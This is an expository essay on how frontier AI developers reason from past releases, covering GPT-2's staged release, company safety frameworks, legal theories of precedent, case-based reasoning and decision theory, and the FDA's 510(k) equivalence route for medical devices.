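# Reasoning from precedent in decisions to release frontier AI models

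## What precedent means and how AI release decisions are made

A precedent is a past decision that people use as a reason to decide a similar new case the same way. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries rely on precedents openly. Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, do something comparable when they decide whether to release a new one. They point out that the new model is no more capable than one already in use, that it has the same safeguards, or that its predecessor did no visible harm. The companies seldom call these comparisons precedents, so treating them as precedents is an interpretation. It is helpful because lawyers and philosophers have long studied what a past decision can and cannot justify, while AI developers have been making such comparisons for only a few years.

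### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights (its trained parameters), training code and dataset, and published a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

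In May OpenAI turned this refusal into a procedure called staged release, in which it would publish a family of models from smallest to largest and study what happened between releases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the purpose was to allow time for risk and benefit analyses as the models grew. There were four stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's first posts gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the last stage on 5 November.

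OpenAI's reasons for release changed from stage to stage. In May it judged that the medium model carried more misuse risk than the small one but substantially less than the full one, and that many others could already train something similar. It also weighed evidence of actual use and experts' guesses about uses it could not see. By August OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and had seen several beneficial applications, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), and on that basis it judged the 774-million-parameter model worth releasing. It then announced that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless research by its partners or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind, which in effect made a clean record at one stage a condition for the next.

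The condition held in November, when OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also cited Cornell University research in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter model 6.07. OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter model, which was already in circulation.

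The two comparisons supported each other. OpenAI thought that misuse would become more likely as generated text grew more reliable and coherent, so the harmless record of a weaker model was weak evidence about a much stronger one. The Cornell scores gave some reason to think that the last two models were close in the respect that mattered. But the result depends on which models are compared. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the 774-million-parameter model and 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, which was released only six months before the full model. If a developer always compares a model with the one just before it, small increases in risk can add up to a large one, a pattern known as risk creep.

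GPT-2's record of harmlessness was also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had not seen anyone use the model to do harm, but it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2, that is, train it further on their own texts, to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

OpenAI also considered evidence other than the record of GPT-2's smaller versions. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and meant to publish it in defiance of OpenAI's policy. Withholding the last version was becoming less effective, regardless of what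 had happened with the smaller ones.

### How a company decides on a release today

In 2019 OpenAI improvised its release procedure. Most large developers now have a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards those capabilities require. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks as they stood in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The details differ, but the usual order of events is as follows.

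The developer first tests the model for dangerous abilities. The most common subjects are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model can have abilities it doesn't show at first, so seven of the twelve companies say they try to draw out its full capabilities during testing. Anthropic, for example, tests versions without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because it assumes that someone who stole the model could remove that training.

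The developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks have such thresholds. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. OpenAI has two levels: "High", for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", for those that open a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards for "Critical" capabilities even during development. Some thresholds also name a baseline, such as the tools people had in 2021, so that they measure marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds rather than its total risk.

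If the model reaches a threshold, the company must put the matching safeguards in place, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access and protecting the weights from theft. Nine of the frameworks set conditions under which the company would hold back a deployment. Senior staff then sign off on the release. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR compared, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the deployment of a model that needs the stronger safeguards, and the company notifies its board and a separate trust. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. On release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. GPT-2 had a short forerunner, a "model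 card" that described its biases.

Developers compare a new model with earlier ones at the very start of the process. Anthropic's 2025 framework included a preliminary check of whether a new model was "notably more capable" than its predecessors. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it showed a fourfold gain on risk-relevant tasks, measured in effective computing power, or if six months of further training and better techniques for drawing out abilities had accumulated. If neither condition was met, Anthropic could rely on earlier work, though the responsible officer could still order a comprehensive assessment. This saves a great deal of testing, but it means that a model can skip close examination based on a preliminary judgment that it is similar to earlier models.

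Inside a company, the people who sign off on a release can refuse, and the board can intervene. Outside it, powers to overrule the company have grown but remain uneven. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that California's SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding on it. The state can fine a developer up to one million dollars for each breach. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar in most respects, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission. Article 93 of that Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the United States, Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 under a government order and later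 restored it. These powers do not amount to a general licensing system in which a public body must approve each frontier model before release, so the company ordinarily makes the decision.

### Three uses of a past release

"We released a similar model before" can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A precedent can serve as evidence, which the legal philosopher Grant Lamond calls theoretical authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. If competent people made the earlier decision with good information and enough time, there is reason to believe it was correct. If the facts of the new case are the same, the same decision is probably correct again. What happened after the earlier decision can add to the evidence, and OpenAI used its 774-million-parameter model in this way. Such an argument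 needs both good evidence from the earlier case and a close similarity between the cases. A record without known misuse is weak evidence if nobody could have detected the misuse, or if the new model can do something the old one could not.

A past release can also set a standard of fair treatment. If a regulator let one company release a model with certain abilities and safeguards, a second company with an equivalent model can complain if the regulator refuses. This argument has force even when nobody has learned anything new about the risk. But as Lamond writes, "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." If the first model should not have been released, its maker got an undeserved benefit, and the second company has no right to the same one. Fairness is a stronger reason to follow precedent where several answers were acceptable to begin with. For instance, no single number of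 weeks for outside testing is uniquely correct, so once a regulator has allowed one company six, it has a reason to allow the next company six.

In the third use, people treat the past decision as an authority to follow whether or not it was right. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (2007) that this distinguishes legal precedent from ordinary analogy. People who reason by analogy choose a past case because they find it instructive, whereas a judge must follow a binding precedent even if she disagrees with it. This is unusual outside institutions. Lamond notes that individuals normally feel free to change their minds, and that a company which orders stationery from a supplier in January has set no precedent for its next order.

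The GPT-2 episode comes close to the third use. By November 2019 others had released larger language models, and the original case for going slowly had weakened. OpenAI still kept to its plan, to give the research community "a test case of a full staged release process". The earlier decision counted because OpenAI had made it and wanted others to be able to learn from it. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, had earlier told MIT Technology Review that staged release did little good in this case because the work was easy to replicate, but that it might be useful because "it sets a precedent for future projects".

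Of the three claims, only the first, that the earlier release is evidence about the new one, bears on whether the new model is dangerous. A developer may have good reasons of fairness or consistency to treat two models alike, but the new model may still cause harm that the earlier one did not. The first step in testing a comparison is therefore to establish which claim the company is making. If the company offers the comparison as evidence, the next step is to examine how it knows that the earlier release went well.

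### Arguments for and against following precedent

The best-known general defence of precedent is Schauer's article "Precedent", published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1987. Among the arguments he considered is fairness, since like cases deserve like treatment. Another is predictability, since people can plan if they know that tomorrow's decision will resemble yesterday's. A third is economy of effort, since no institution can reopen every question each time it comes up. Schauer also pointed out that future cases constrain a judge as well as past ones. If she knows that others will follow today's decision, she has to ask whether she would accept the same result in all similar cases, including those where she would dislike it.

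All four carry over to AI releases to some extent. Customers and regulators benefit from being able to predict what a developer will require of its next model. Repeating every test for every minor revision would take evaluators' time away from harder questions. The forward-looking argument may be the most valuable of the four. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating some. A company that thinks this way has a reason to treat a harmless model more strictly than that model requires, as practice for a dangerous one.

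The argument from fairness is weaker than it looks, as Schauer later argued. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a 2018 symposium essay, he dismissed the maxim that like cases should be treated alike as almost empty, since any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. He thought a system of precedent requires people to treat different cases alike, sometimes despite relevant differences, for the sake of stability, predictability, coherence and control over decision-makers. He compared it to a pass/fail grade, which gives brilliant and barely adequate students the same mark.

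A court may be right to follow precedent even when this makes some individual results worse, because it keeps the law consistent. The argument is weaker for AI releases. Consistency is least valuable when a single wrong decision could do great harm, and the difference that the decision-maker agrees to overlook between two models could be a dangerous new ability.

Two further objections concern the early cases. If a mistaken decision binds the next one, the mistake is repeated, and the growing line of decisions makes the original harder to question. Developers also knew least about the first releases in any class, so a rule that gives those decisions special weight relies most on the least informed decisions.

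The other objection is that the first case has too much influence on how people think about later ones. In a later article, "Do Cases Make Bad Law?" (2006), Schauer worried that judges who make general rules while deciding a particular dispute will give too much weight to the facts in front of them. Psychologists describe related biases, such as staying close to the first figure one hears and overrating whatever comes easily to mind. GPT-2's release came with a debate about fake news, so a developer who used it as a template for later release decisions would look first for convincing false text, and might test less carefully for the ability to help with a cyberattack. The legal scholar Emily Sherwin, in a reply to Schauer, found his worry persuasive but thought that precedent could also help correct the problem, because judges who consult earlier decisions see a wider range of facts than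 their own case supplies. She thought this useful even if they have no good reason to follow those decisions. Her point suggests that past releases could have a modest use as examples that remind evaluators what to look for. This requires many varied cases, including bad ones, so comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor is not enough.

### How AI companies differ from courts

Much of the legal argument for precedent depends on features of courts that AI companies lack. A judge has no stake in the outcome, whereas a company deciding whether its own model is safe enough earns money if the answer is yes. The company also picks the source case, the past model with which it compares the new one. The American Legal Realists, a school of legal scholars, suspected that even judges choose the result first and then find a precedent to support it among the many available. Schauer reports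 that most empirical studies find precedent only rarely constrains the US Supreme Court, although its opinions constantly cite earlier cases. If precedent rarely constrains judges who must answer an opposing party in public, there is little reason to expect it to do more to constrain a company that has a stake in the result and no opposing party to answer.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral "staged release board" decide which outsiders get early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that the developer would cut off their access for reporting unflattering results. The developer would still control the release itself.

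Courts also publish their reasons. A common-law judgment normally sets out the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling and the result, and later judges need all of this to tell whether a difference between two cases matters. A system card contains some of the same elements, but the company writes it and chooses what to leave out, sometimes for good reasons, since a full account of a weapons test could be dangerous. Commercial secrecy was already an obstacle in 2019, when OpenAI found it difficult to talk with other groups about unreleased models because this meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems. Outsiders may therefore learn that a company judged two models similar but lack the information they would need to dispute that judgment.

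Finally, a court cannot drop a precedent just because it has become inconvenient. It must either follow the earlier case or distinguish it by showing that the new case differs in a way that matters. Some courts can also overrule their own past decisions, but they generally want a stronger reason than a belief that the decision was wrong. AI companies have no such duty. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for their own revision. This is sensible because knowledge of the risks is still changing quickly, and it lets companies correct old errors more easily than courts can. Google DeepMind added in an early 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. California's fines do not solve the problem, because they punish a company for breaking a framework it wrote itself. If an earlier decision stands in the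 way of a release, the company can change the rule behind that decision.

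## How a past decision constrains a new one

The duty to follow or distinguish a precedent doesn't specify how large a difference between two cases must be to matter. Legal theorists disagree about this because they disagree about what carries over from the earlier decision. It could be a rule the court laid down, only the outcome on those facts, the court's ranking of the reasons on each side, or just a resemblance between the cases.

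In a hypothetical case, a company released model A, which refuses harmful requests and is monitored in use. Model A could help people exploit publicly known software flaws, which counted against release. Model B is the same in all these respects, but it can also find unknown software flaws unaided. The company must now decide whether releasing A commits it to releasing B.

### Precedent as a rule

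On the most familiar view, the rule view, a precedent works much like a statute. Lamond's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away property he holds for someone else. The trustee has the legal power to transfer the property, and the recipient does not know the transfer is wrong. The court still orders the recipient to return the property because it was trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust and she paid nothing for it. On the rule view, the court has made a rule that anyone who receives property under those three conditions must return it. Lawyers call the ruling that binds later courts the ratio decidendi, or ratio.

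The company's ratio for model A might be that it may release any model that refuses harmful requests, as long as it monitors how the model is used. Model B meets both conditions, so the rule covers B, even though nobody considered B's new ability when writing the rule. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend a strict form of this view, in which a later court must either apply the rule or, if it has the power, overrule the earlier case. A company that followed them could still hold model B back, but it would have to admit that it was changing its policy.

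Real courts have more room than this. Suppose a later recipient also paid nothing for the trust property, but relied on the gift and used it as security for a loan. A court may distinguish the earlier case and let her keep the property. Lamond finds only two formal limits on this power: the new ruling must keep the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still produce the old result in the old case. The company could therefore add "unless the model can find unknown software flaws unaided" to its rule, since the rule would still permit model A's release. It could not add "unless the model can help people exploit public flaws", because model A can do that and the rule would no longer permit its release.

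The main objection to the rule view also concerns the power to distinguish. People make rules to treat a whole class of cases alike despite individual differences, so a court that can add an exception whenever it finds a good one seems to have no rule. It is also odd that England's Court of Appeal, which cannot overrule the country's highest court, can narrow that court's rulings in this way. Defenders of the rule view reply that a later court should make only the exceptions that the earlier court would have made, or that it should presume against making any. Lamond answers that courts observe neither restriction.

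Other theorists say that the principle behind a decision binds later courts, whatever words the earlier court used. This fits the way judges write, with long justifications and little care for the exact wording of the ratio. It would also help with model B. If the company released A because A added little to what attackers could already do, that justification does not extend to a model that finds flaws nobody knew about. However, courts also distinguish cases for reasons unrelated to the earlier justification. And if principles were binding, a court would have to extend each decision to every case its principle reached, which courts do not think they must do.

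### The a fortiori test

Under a more modest account, which theorists call the a fortiori test or the result model, an earlier decision binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the same outcome. Hardly anyone disputes that if a company was right to release model A, it would be right to release a model that is just like A but has an additional safeguard. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, "with stronger reason".

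The philosopher John Horty made "at least as strong" exact by describing each case as a set of factors, features that count for or against a given decision. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, restates the definition. Let X be a past case in which the decision was to release, and Y a new case. Y is at least as strong as X for release if two conditions hold:

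- every factor for release in X is also in Y (X_for ⊆ Y_for, where ⊆ means "is contained in");
- every factor against release in Y was already in X (Y_against ⊆ X_against).

If both hold, the decision-maker must release Y. If either fails, the precedent leaves her free to decide either way.

Model A has two factors for release, {refusal, monitoring}, and one against, {known flaws}. Model B has the same factors for release, so it meets the first condition. But its factors against are {known flaws, unknown flaws}, and this set is not contained in A's because A has no unknown flaws factor. Releasing A therefore does not bind the company to release B. The company may still release B, but it has to defend that decision on other grounds.

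Now suppose the company leaves the new ability out of its description of B, perhaps because it never tested for that ability. B's factors against release are then just {known flaws}, so the two descriptions are identical and the test requires release. A seems to bind B only because the description omits the one factor that separates them. The reasoning is valid in both versions, so someone who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong.

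Critics of the a fortiori test usually complain that it binds too rarely. One new factor on the other side, however minor, is enough to escape a precedent. Researchers on trade-secret law commonly use a list of 26 factors, which allows 2^26 (about 67 million) descriptions of a case, so a lawyer can nearly always find a difference. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) proposes comparing cases one issue at a time. Each issue in its scheme depends on at most five lower-level elements, which can combine in only 32 ways, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle every combination in the scheme. A developer could similarly compare models separately on biological weapons, cyberattacks and so on. The decision on model A could then be a binding precedent for model B on biological weapons, while the question about cyberattacks stayed open.

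This weakness is partly useful for AI releases, because a precedent for release stops applying as soon as a model has a new dangerous ability. But under the same test, a company that once withheld a model can escape that precedent by pointing to any new factor in favour of release, such as an additional filter, even if the filter does little.

A set of past decisions can also violate the test. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example from trade-secret law. The plaintiff wins the first case, but the defendant wins the second, even though the second is stronger for the plaintiff. The first decision then requires a court to decide a third case for the plaintiff, while the second requires it to decide that same case for the defendant. A developer whose past release decisions were inconsistent would be in the same position, and could cite whichever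 decision suited it.

### Precedent as a ranking of reasons

The a fortiori test ignores why the earlier court decided as it did. In Lamond's view, a precedent records a judgment about the balance of reasons. In the trust case, the court held that the breach of trust and the lack of payment outweighed the recipient's good faith. Later courts must treat that judgment as correct. They may distinguish the case because of something absent from it, but not because of something the court already weighed.

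Horty built a formal version, the reason model, and developed it with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012). They also showed that the model is compatible with the idea that precedents make rules, provided the rules are defeasible, meaning that a stronger consideration can override them.

In this model, a case has three parts: its factors X, its outcome, and the decision-maker's reason R, which consists of some or all of the factors in X that favor that outcome. Each case implies that any set of factors containing R outranks any set of opposing factors present in X. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors both above and below another. A new decision is permissible if adding it to a consistent collection keeps the collection consistent.

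Suppose the company released model A for the stated reason that it refuses harmful requests (R is {refusal}). The company thereby ranked {refusal} above {known flaws}. If it then withheld model B because B can help people exploit known flaws, it would reverse that ranking and contradict itself. If it instead withheld B because B can find unknown flaws, it would rank {unknown flaws} above {refusal}, which is consistent with its earlier decision because it has never compared those two factors. The company may therefore withhold B under the reason model, as it may under the a fortiori test, but the reason model also restricts the reasons it can give.

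The company may also release B. If it does so for the same stated reason, it ranks {refusal} above {unknown flaws} for the first time, and it will have to release the next model with both features too, unless there is a new reason not to. Releasing B therefore sets a more important precedent than releasing A did, even if the company thinks it is merely following A.

The two accounts disagree about a model C that refuses harmful requests and can help exploit known flaws, but whose use the company does not monitor. Under the a fortiori test, the company is free to withhold C, because C lacks monitoring, one of A's factors for release. Under the reason model, the company must release C, because its stated reason for releasing A, refusal, also applies to C and has already outweighed the only factor against C. A reason that cites fewer factors binds more future cases. If the company had said that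 it released A because of refusal and monitoring together, it would be free to withhold C.

Courts sometimes add a condition that an earlier decision did not state. Mullins imagines a court which held that an airline discriminated by refusing to carry a passenger's dog. The court's reason was that the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court did not rely on that. A later court that does not want to protect unleashed dogs could reinterpret the decision as covering only leashed assistance animals. English judges have done this in real cases. The doctrine of common employment once protected employers from liability when one employee injured another, and the House of Lords avoided it by reading earlier cases as applying only when both employees were engaged in the same activity.

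Mullins shows that if later courts could reread every stated reason to include all the factors that favoured the outcome, the reason model would require exactly the same decisions as the a fortiori test, and the stated reasons would make no difference. Horty replies that such rereading is really overruling. Mullins partly agrees, but calls it a constrained kind, since the later court cannot change the facts or result of the old case or cite a factor that was absent from it. Distinguishing a case adds to what the body of decisions settles, whereas rereading one removes something. Mullins also thinks the original wording has an informal influence, because a court will find it harder to adopt a new reading of a case once other decisions have relied on an earlier one. An AI company has few published decisions of this kind to hold it to its original reasons.

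### HYPO, CATO and the choice of factors

Factors came into legal theory from computer programs. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts built HYPO, a program for trade-secret disputes. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, a survey of the field, stress that HYPO constructed arguments for both parties rather than using past cases to produce a single answer. Given a new dispute, HYPO found the past cases that shared the most relevant features with it and cited one for the first side. It then responded for the other side by pointing out differences between the cited case and the new dispute or by citing a counterexample. Finally, it drafted the first side's reply.

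CATO, HYPO's successor, taught law students to argue in this way. It arranged factors in a hierarchy, with specific factors supporting or opposing more abstract ones, so students could argue about how much a difference between cases mattered. A student could play down a difference by showing that two specific factors supported the same abstract conclusion, or play it up by showing that they supported different ones.

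A company can make the same moves with models A and B. At a low level of abstraction, helping people exploit public flaws and finding unknown flaws unaided are two factors. At a higher level, they are a single factor, "can assist with cyberattacks". A company that works at the higher level can truthfully say that A already had this factor and that B adds nothing new, and the a fortiori test will then require release. Courts face a similar choice. Lamond discusses a case in which a decomposing snail in an opaque bottle of ginger beer made a woman ill, and the manufacturer was liable although she had no contract with it. The case could be a precedent about drinks, consumable goods, or anything that can injure people if made carelessly. The court's reasoning usually supports one level over the others, but sometimes it leaves the choice open.

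Test scores pose another problem because they vary by degree, while a factor is either present or absent. *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, by Bench-Capon and Atkinson, handles degrees in a separate step, where someone decides which factors the facts support before precedent applies. Suppose that model A was released after it found 2 of 100 hidden flaws on a test, and that model B, which is otherwise similar, finds 30. If the cut-off is 10, B has a factor that A lacks and the precedent does not bind, but if the cut-off is 50, neither model has the factor and the precedent binds. A capability threshold in a safety framework is this kind of cut-off, so whoever sets it also largely decides which earlier releases will count as precedents.

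Missing information causes the most trouble. If a court has no evidence about whether a dog was on a leash and concludes that it was loose, it is relying on what logicians call the closed-world assumption, that whatever the record does not show is false. Mullins says that whether to make this assumption has to be judged factor by factor. It is a bad assumption for dangerous abilities, since a description of model B may omit unknown flaws only because nobody looked for them. The absence of a factor can also be neutral. In a trade-secret case, it counts against a defendant if he bribed the plaintiff's employee, but it does not count in his favour if he didn't.

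People who use the formal accounts must still decide for themselves how to describe a case. Defenders of these accounts can fairly reply that every method of comparison requires this choice, and that a list of factors at least lets critics see it. In court, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to add any factor the other side left out. A company deciding whether to release a model has no such opponent, but it could partly make up for this by fixing the list before testing begins or by letting outside evaluators add to it.

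### Whether analogy constrains anything

When no precedent covers a case, lawyers argue by analogy. Lamond says that analogies, unlike precedents, never bind. Their strength depends on how specific the similarity is. If the law allows people to consent to a tattoo, there is a strong argument for allowing them to consent to decorative branding, whereas an argument from boxing to other consensual injuries is weaker. What counts as similar depends on the legal question. A knife is like a gun if the question is about weapons, and like a teaspoon if it is about cutlery.

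Alexander and Sherwin doubt that analogy to past cases is a distinct form of reasoning. Any two cases are alike in some respects, as Schauer observed, so a judge needs some basis for deciding which similarities matter. If she uses a rule or principle to decide, that rule or principle determines the outcome. If she relies on her own sense of what is right, she is judging the new case on its merits and the old one does not constrain her. In AI releases, likewise, the claim that model B is similar to model A supports no conclusion about releasing B until someone specifies how they are similar. They must then show that this similarity determines the risk.

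One reply is that reasons can constrain a later decision without amounting to a rule. A judge can ask why the earlier court decided as it did and whether those considerations apply here, even if she could not state them as a general rule. Theorists who reject the rule view argue similarly. Stevens's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning by Precedent* (2016), compares theories based on rules with theories based on analogy and finds the rule-based theories untenable. Alexander had objected that the a fortiori test needs some way of measuring the strength of cases. Horty replies that his test compares sets of factors without weighing them, and that a judge can apply it equally well whether or not she agrees with the precedent. This answers the objection only once the parties have agreed on the factors.

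Lamond (2014), in *Analogical Reasoning in the Common Law*, partly agrees with the sceptics. He defends analogies that help to classify new facts, as well as close analogies, which draw on other parts of the same legal doctrine. Distant analogies, which draw on different doctrines, are the most open to criticism, and he thinks they deserve a smaller role than lawyers often give them.

### Case-based reasoning in computing

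Engineers have had to make comparisons between cases work in practice. Case-based reasoning is a method of solving a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. One of Aamodt and Plaza's examples is a drilling engineer who has lived through two blowouts. When the critical measurements match one of them, he remembers it, including perhaps a mistake he made then and can now avoid. They describe the method as a cycle:

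1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse the knowledge in them to propose a solution.
3. Revise the solution after testing it, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to be useful later, including the reasons for any failure.

A company that releases model B because model A was similar and did no harm has gone through the first two steps. The survey treats the revise step as necessary too, and allows the test to be either real-world use or a teacher's evaluation. Real use is a good test when failure would do little harm. If model B could do serious harm within days, the company has to complete the revise step before release. OpenAI's pauses between the versions of GPT-2 served as a kind of revise step.

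Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problem people meet tend to recur (Leake, 1996, *CBR in Context*). Both assumptions are reasonable for a mechanic who diagnoses cars, but the second is doubtful for frontier models, because each generation may bring new problems. Leake claims that the first assumption will hold if one describes the problems in the right way, and finding the right way is a large part of the work. A physician may recall an earlier patient because of a shared symptom or hair colour, but only the symptom is a reason to give the same treatment.

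Designers of such systems must also decide how to handle a feature that is missing from the stored cases. According to Aamodt and Plaza, a system may disregard the feature or ask the user to explain it. A system that disregarded B's ability to find unknown flaws would report a perfect match with A, the same error as leaving the factor out of the a fortiori test. PROTOS, a program built at the University of Texas, required the user to explain how an unfamiliar feature related to its existing knowledge. Release procedures could similarly require evaluators who find an ability not recorded for any earlier model to stop the comparison until someone has explained what the ability changes.

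Adapting an old solution turned out to be harder than finding an old case. Leake reports that many systems dropped adaptation and proposed the retrieved solution as it was, leaving a human to evaluate and adapt it. He thinks the method can still be useful for new problems, but it becomes a different activity, in which people work out whether and how the old case applies. Commentators who asked whether Bosnia would be "another Vietnam" had to do this because the old case did not already contain the answer.

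### Scoring acts by their record

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) gave reasoning from precedent a mathematical form in *Case-Based Decision Theory*. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* offers an alternative for situations in which people do not know the possible states of the world or their probabilities and cannot easily construct them. A company deciding whether to release a new kind of model is in much the same situation.

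In their theory, a decision-maker has a memory M of past cases. Each case consists of a problem q, the act a that someone chose, and the result r. Faced with a new problem p, she scores each available act as Gilboa and Schmeidler set out:

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

The sum runs over all the cases in M in which someone chose act a. The function s measures how similar the old problem is to the new one, and u is the utility of the result, or how good or bad it was. The decision-maker then picks the act with the highest score.

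Suppose a company remembers two good releases, each with a utility of 1, whose similarities to the new model are 0.9 and 0.6. It also remembers one disastrous release with a utility of −10. The good releases contribute 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. If the disaster's similarity to the new model is 0.1, it contributes −1 and the total is +0.5. If its similarity is 0.2, it contributes −2 and the total is −0.5. An act that nobody has tried scores zero because there is nothing to add up, so the company would prefer releasing the model in the first case and an untried alternative in the second. The preference switches at a similarity of 0.15, but nobody can measure the similarity between two AI models precisely enough to tell 0.1 from 0.2.

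Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) answer the objection that similarity scores are arbitrary by deriving them from a person's choices. If her preferences between acts in various situations satisfy certain consistency conditions, both the similarity function and the utility function follow from them. The scores measure only how similar she treats two cases as being, so a company could be perfectly consistent while badly underestimating how much its new model resembles one that caused harm.

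If the company also makes ten more harmless releases with a similarity of 0.6, they add another 6 to the total, and the disaster's similarity must exceed 0.75 to make the total negative. A similarity-weighted average would not help, because it always has the same sign as the sum. Whether ten harmless releases should count this much depends on whether each one really tested the danger in question, which the formula leaves out.

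The theory also describes a habit companies might want to avoid. A decision-maker has an aspiration level, a result she regards as good enough. *Case-Based Optimization* notes that once some acts reach this level, she will choose only among them, so she may never find the best act even if she faces the same problem repeatedly. On this theory, a developer whose releases keep going well enough would have no reason to find out whether a longer period of outside testing would work better.

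Gilboa and Schmeidler's article also extends the formula so that the past results of one act can affect the score of a similar act. This is useful here because companies can release models in different ways. If the company offered model A only through its own servers and now wants to publish model B's weights, it is comparing two kinds of release as well as two models, and it can't withdraw published weights the way it can shut off access through its servers.

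When no stored case is close, the a fortiori test and the reason model leave the decision open, but the formula still returns a number. Two good releases, each with a similarity of 0.05, give a total of +0.1, which favours release over an untried alternative even though the memory contains almost nothing relevant. A score near zero can mean that strong evidence on both sides cancels out or that there is hardly any evidence, and a kind of harm that has never happened does not lower the score at all. One remedy is to ignore cases below a minimum similarity, as many retrieval systems do, and to investigate the new model directly if none remain. Another is to add imagined cases to the memory. If the company has only the two good releases from the earlier example, an imagined disaster with a utility of −10 and a similarity of 0.2 lowers the total from +1.5 to −0.5. But someone has to choose both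 of those numbers by judging what the new model could do, because they cannot be taken from earlier releases.

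## Medical devices approved as equivalent to earlier devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides thousands of times a year whether a new medical device is similar enough to one already on sale. If it is, the manufacturer can sell the new device without proving its safety independently. This route to market is called 510(k), after the section of the law that created it. The FDA publishes its decisions and keeps a database of recalls, so researchers can check how this kind of reasoning from precedent has turned out, whereas nobody has comparable records for AI models.

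### The test of substantial equivalence

Before 1976 the FDA generally did not review medical devices before they went on sale. The Medical Device Amendments, which became law on 28 May of that year, created three classes of device. Class I covers low-risk products such as toothbrushes, and Class II covers moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, and that regulators know too little about to rely on lighter controls. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply evidence that this particular device is safe and effective.

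A new device starts out in Class III by default. To avoid premarket approval, the manufacturer must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, which is the source case: a device already legally on the market that did not itself need premarket approval. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a guide for manufacturers and the agency's own staff, sets out the decision roughly as follows:

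1. The manufacturer picks one or more predicates and notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device.
2. The FDA asks whether the device has the same intended use as the predicate. A device for a different disease or group of patients can still pass, unless the difference may affect safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison cannot settle.
3. The FDA compares the technology, including materials, design and energy source. If nothing significant has changed, the devices are equivalent.
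4. If something significant has changed, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one. The change must also not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".
5. A device that passes joins the predicate's class and can become a predicate itself. A device that fails because it has a new use or raises different questions needs premarket approval or, if it is eligible, can take a separate route called De Novo. If the application failed only because data were missing, the manufacturer can apply again.

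The FDA distinguishes a precedent at the fourth step. A change that raises different questions plays the same role as the new factor in model B. Because model B could find unknown software flaws, the company did not have to follow its decision about model A.

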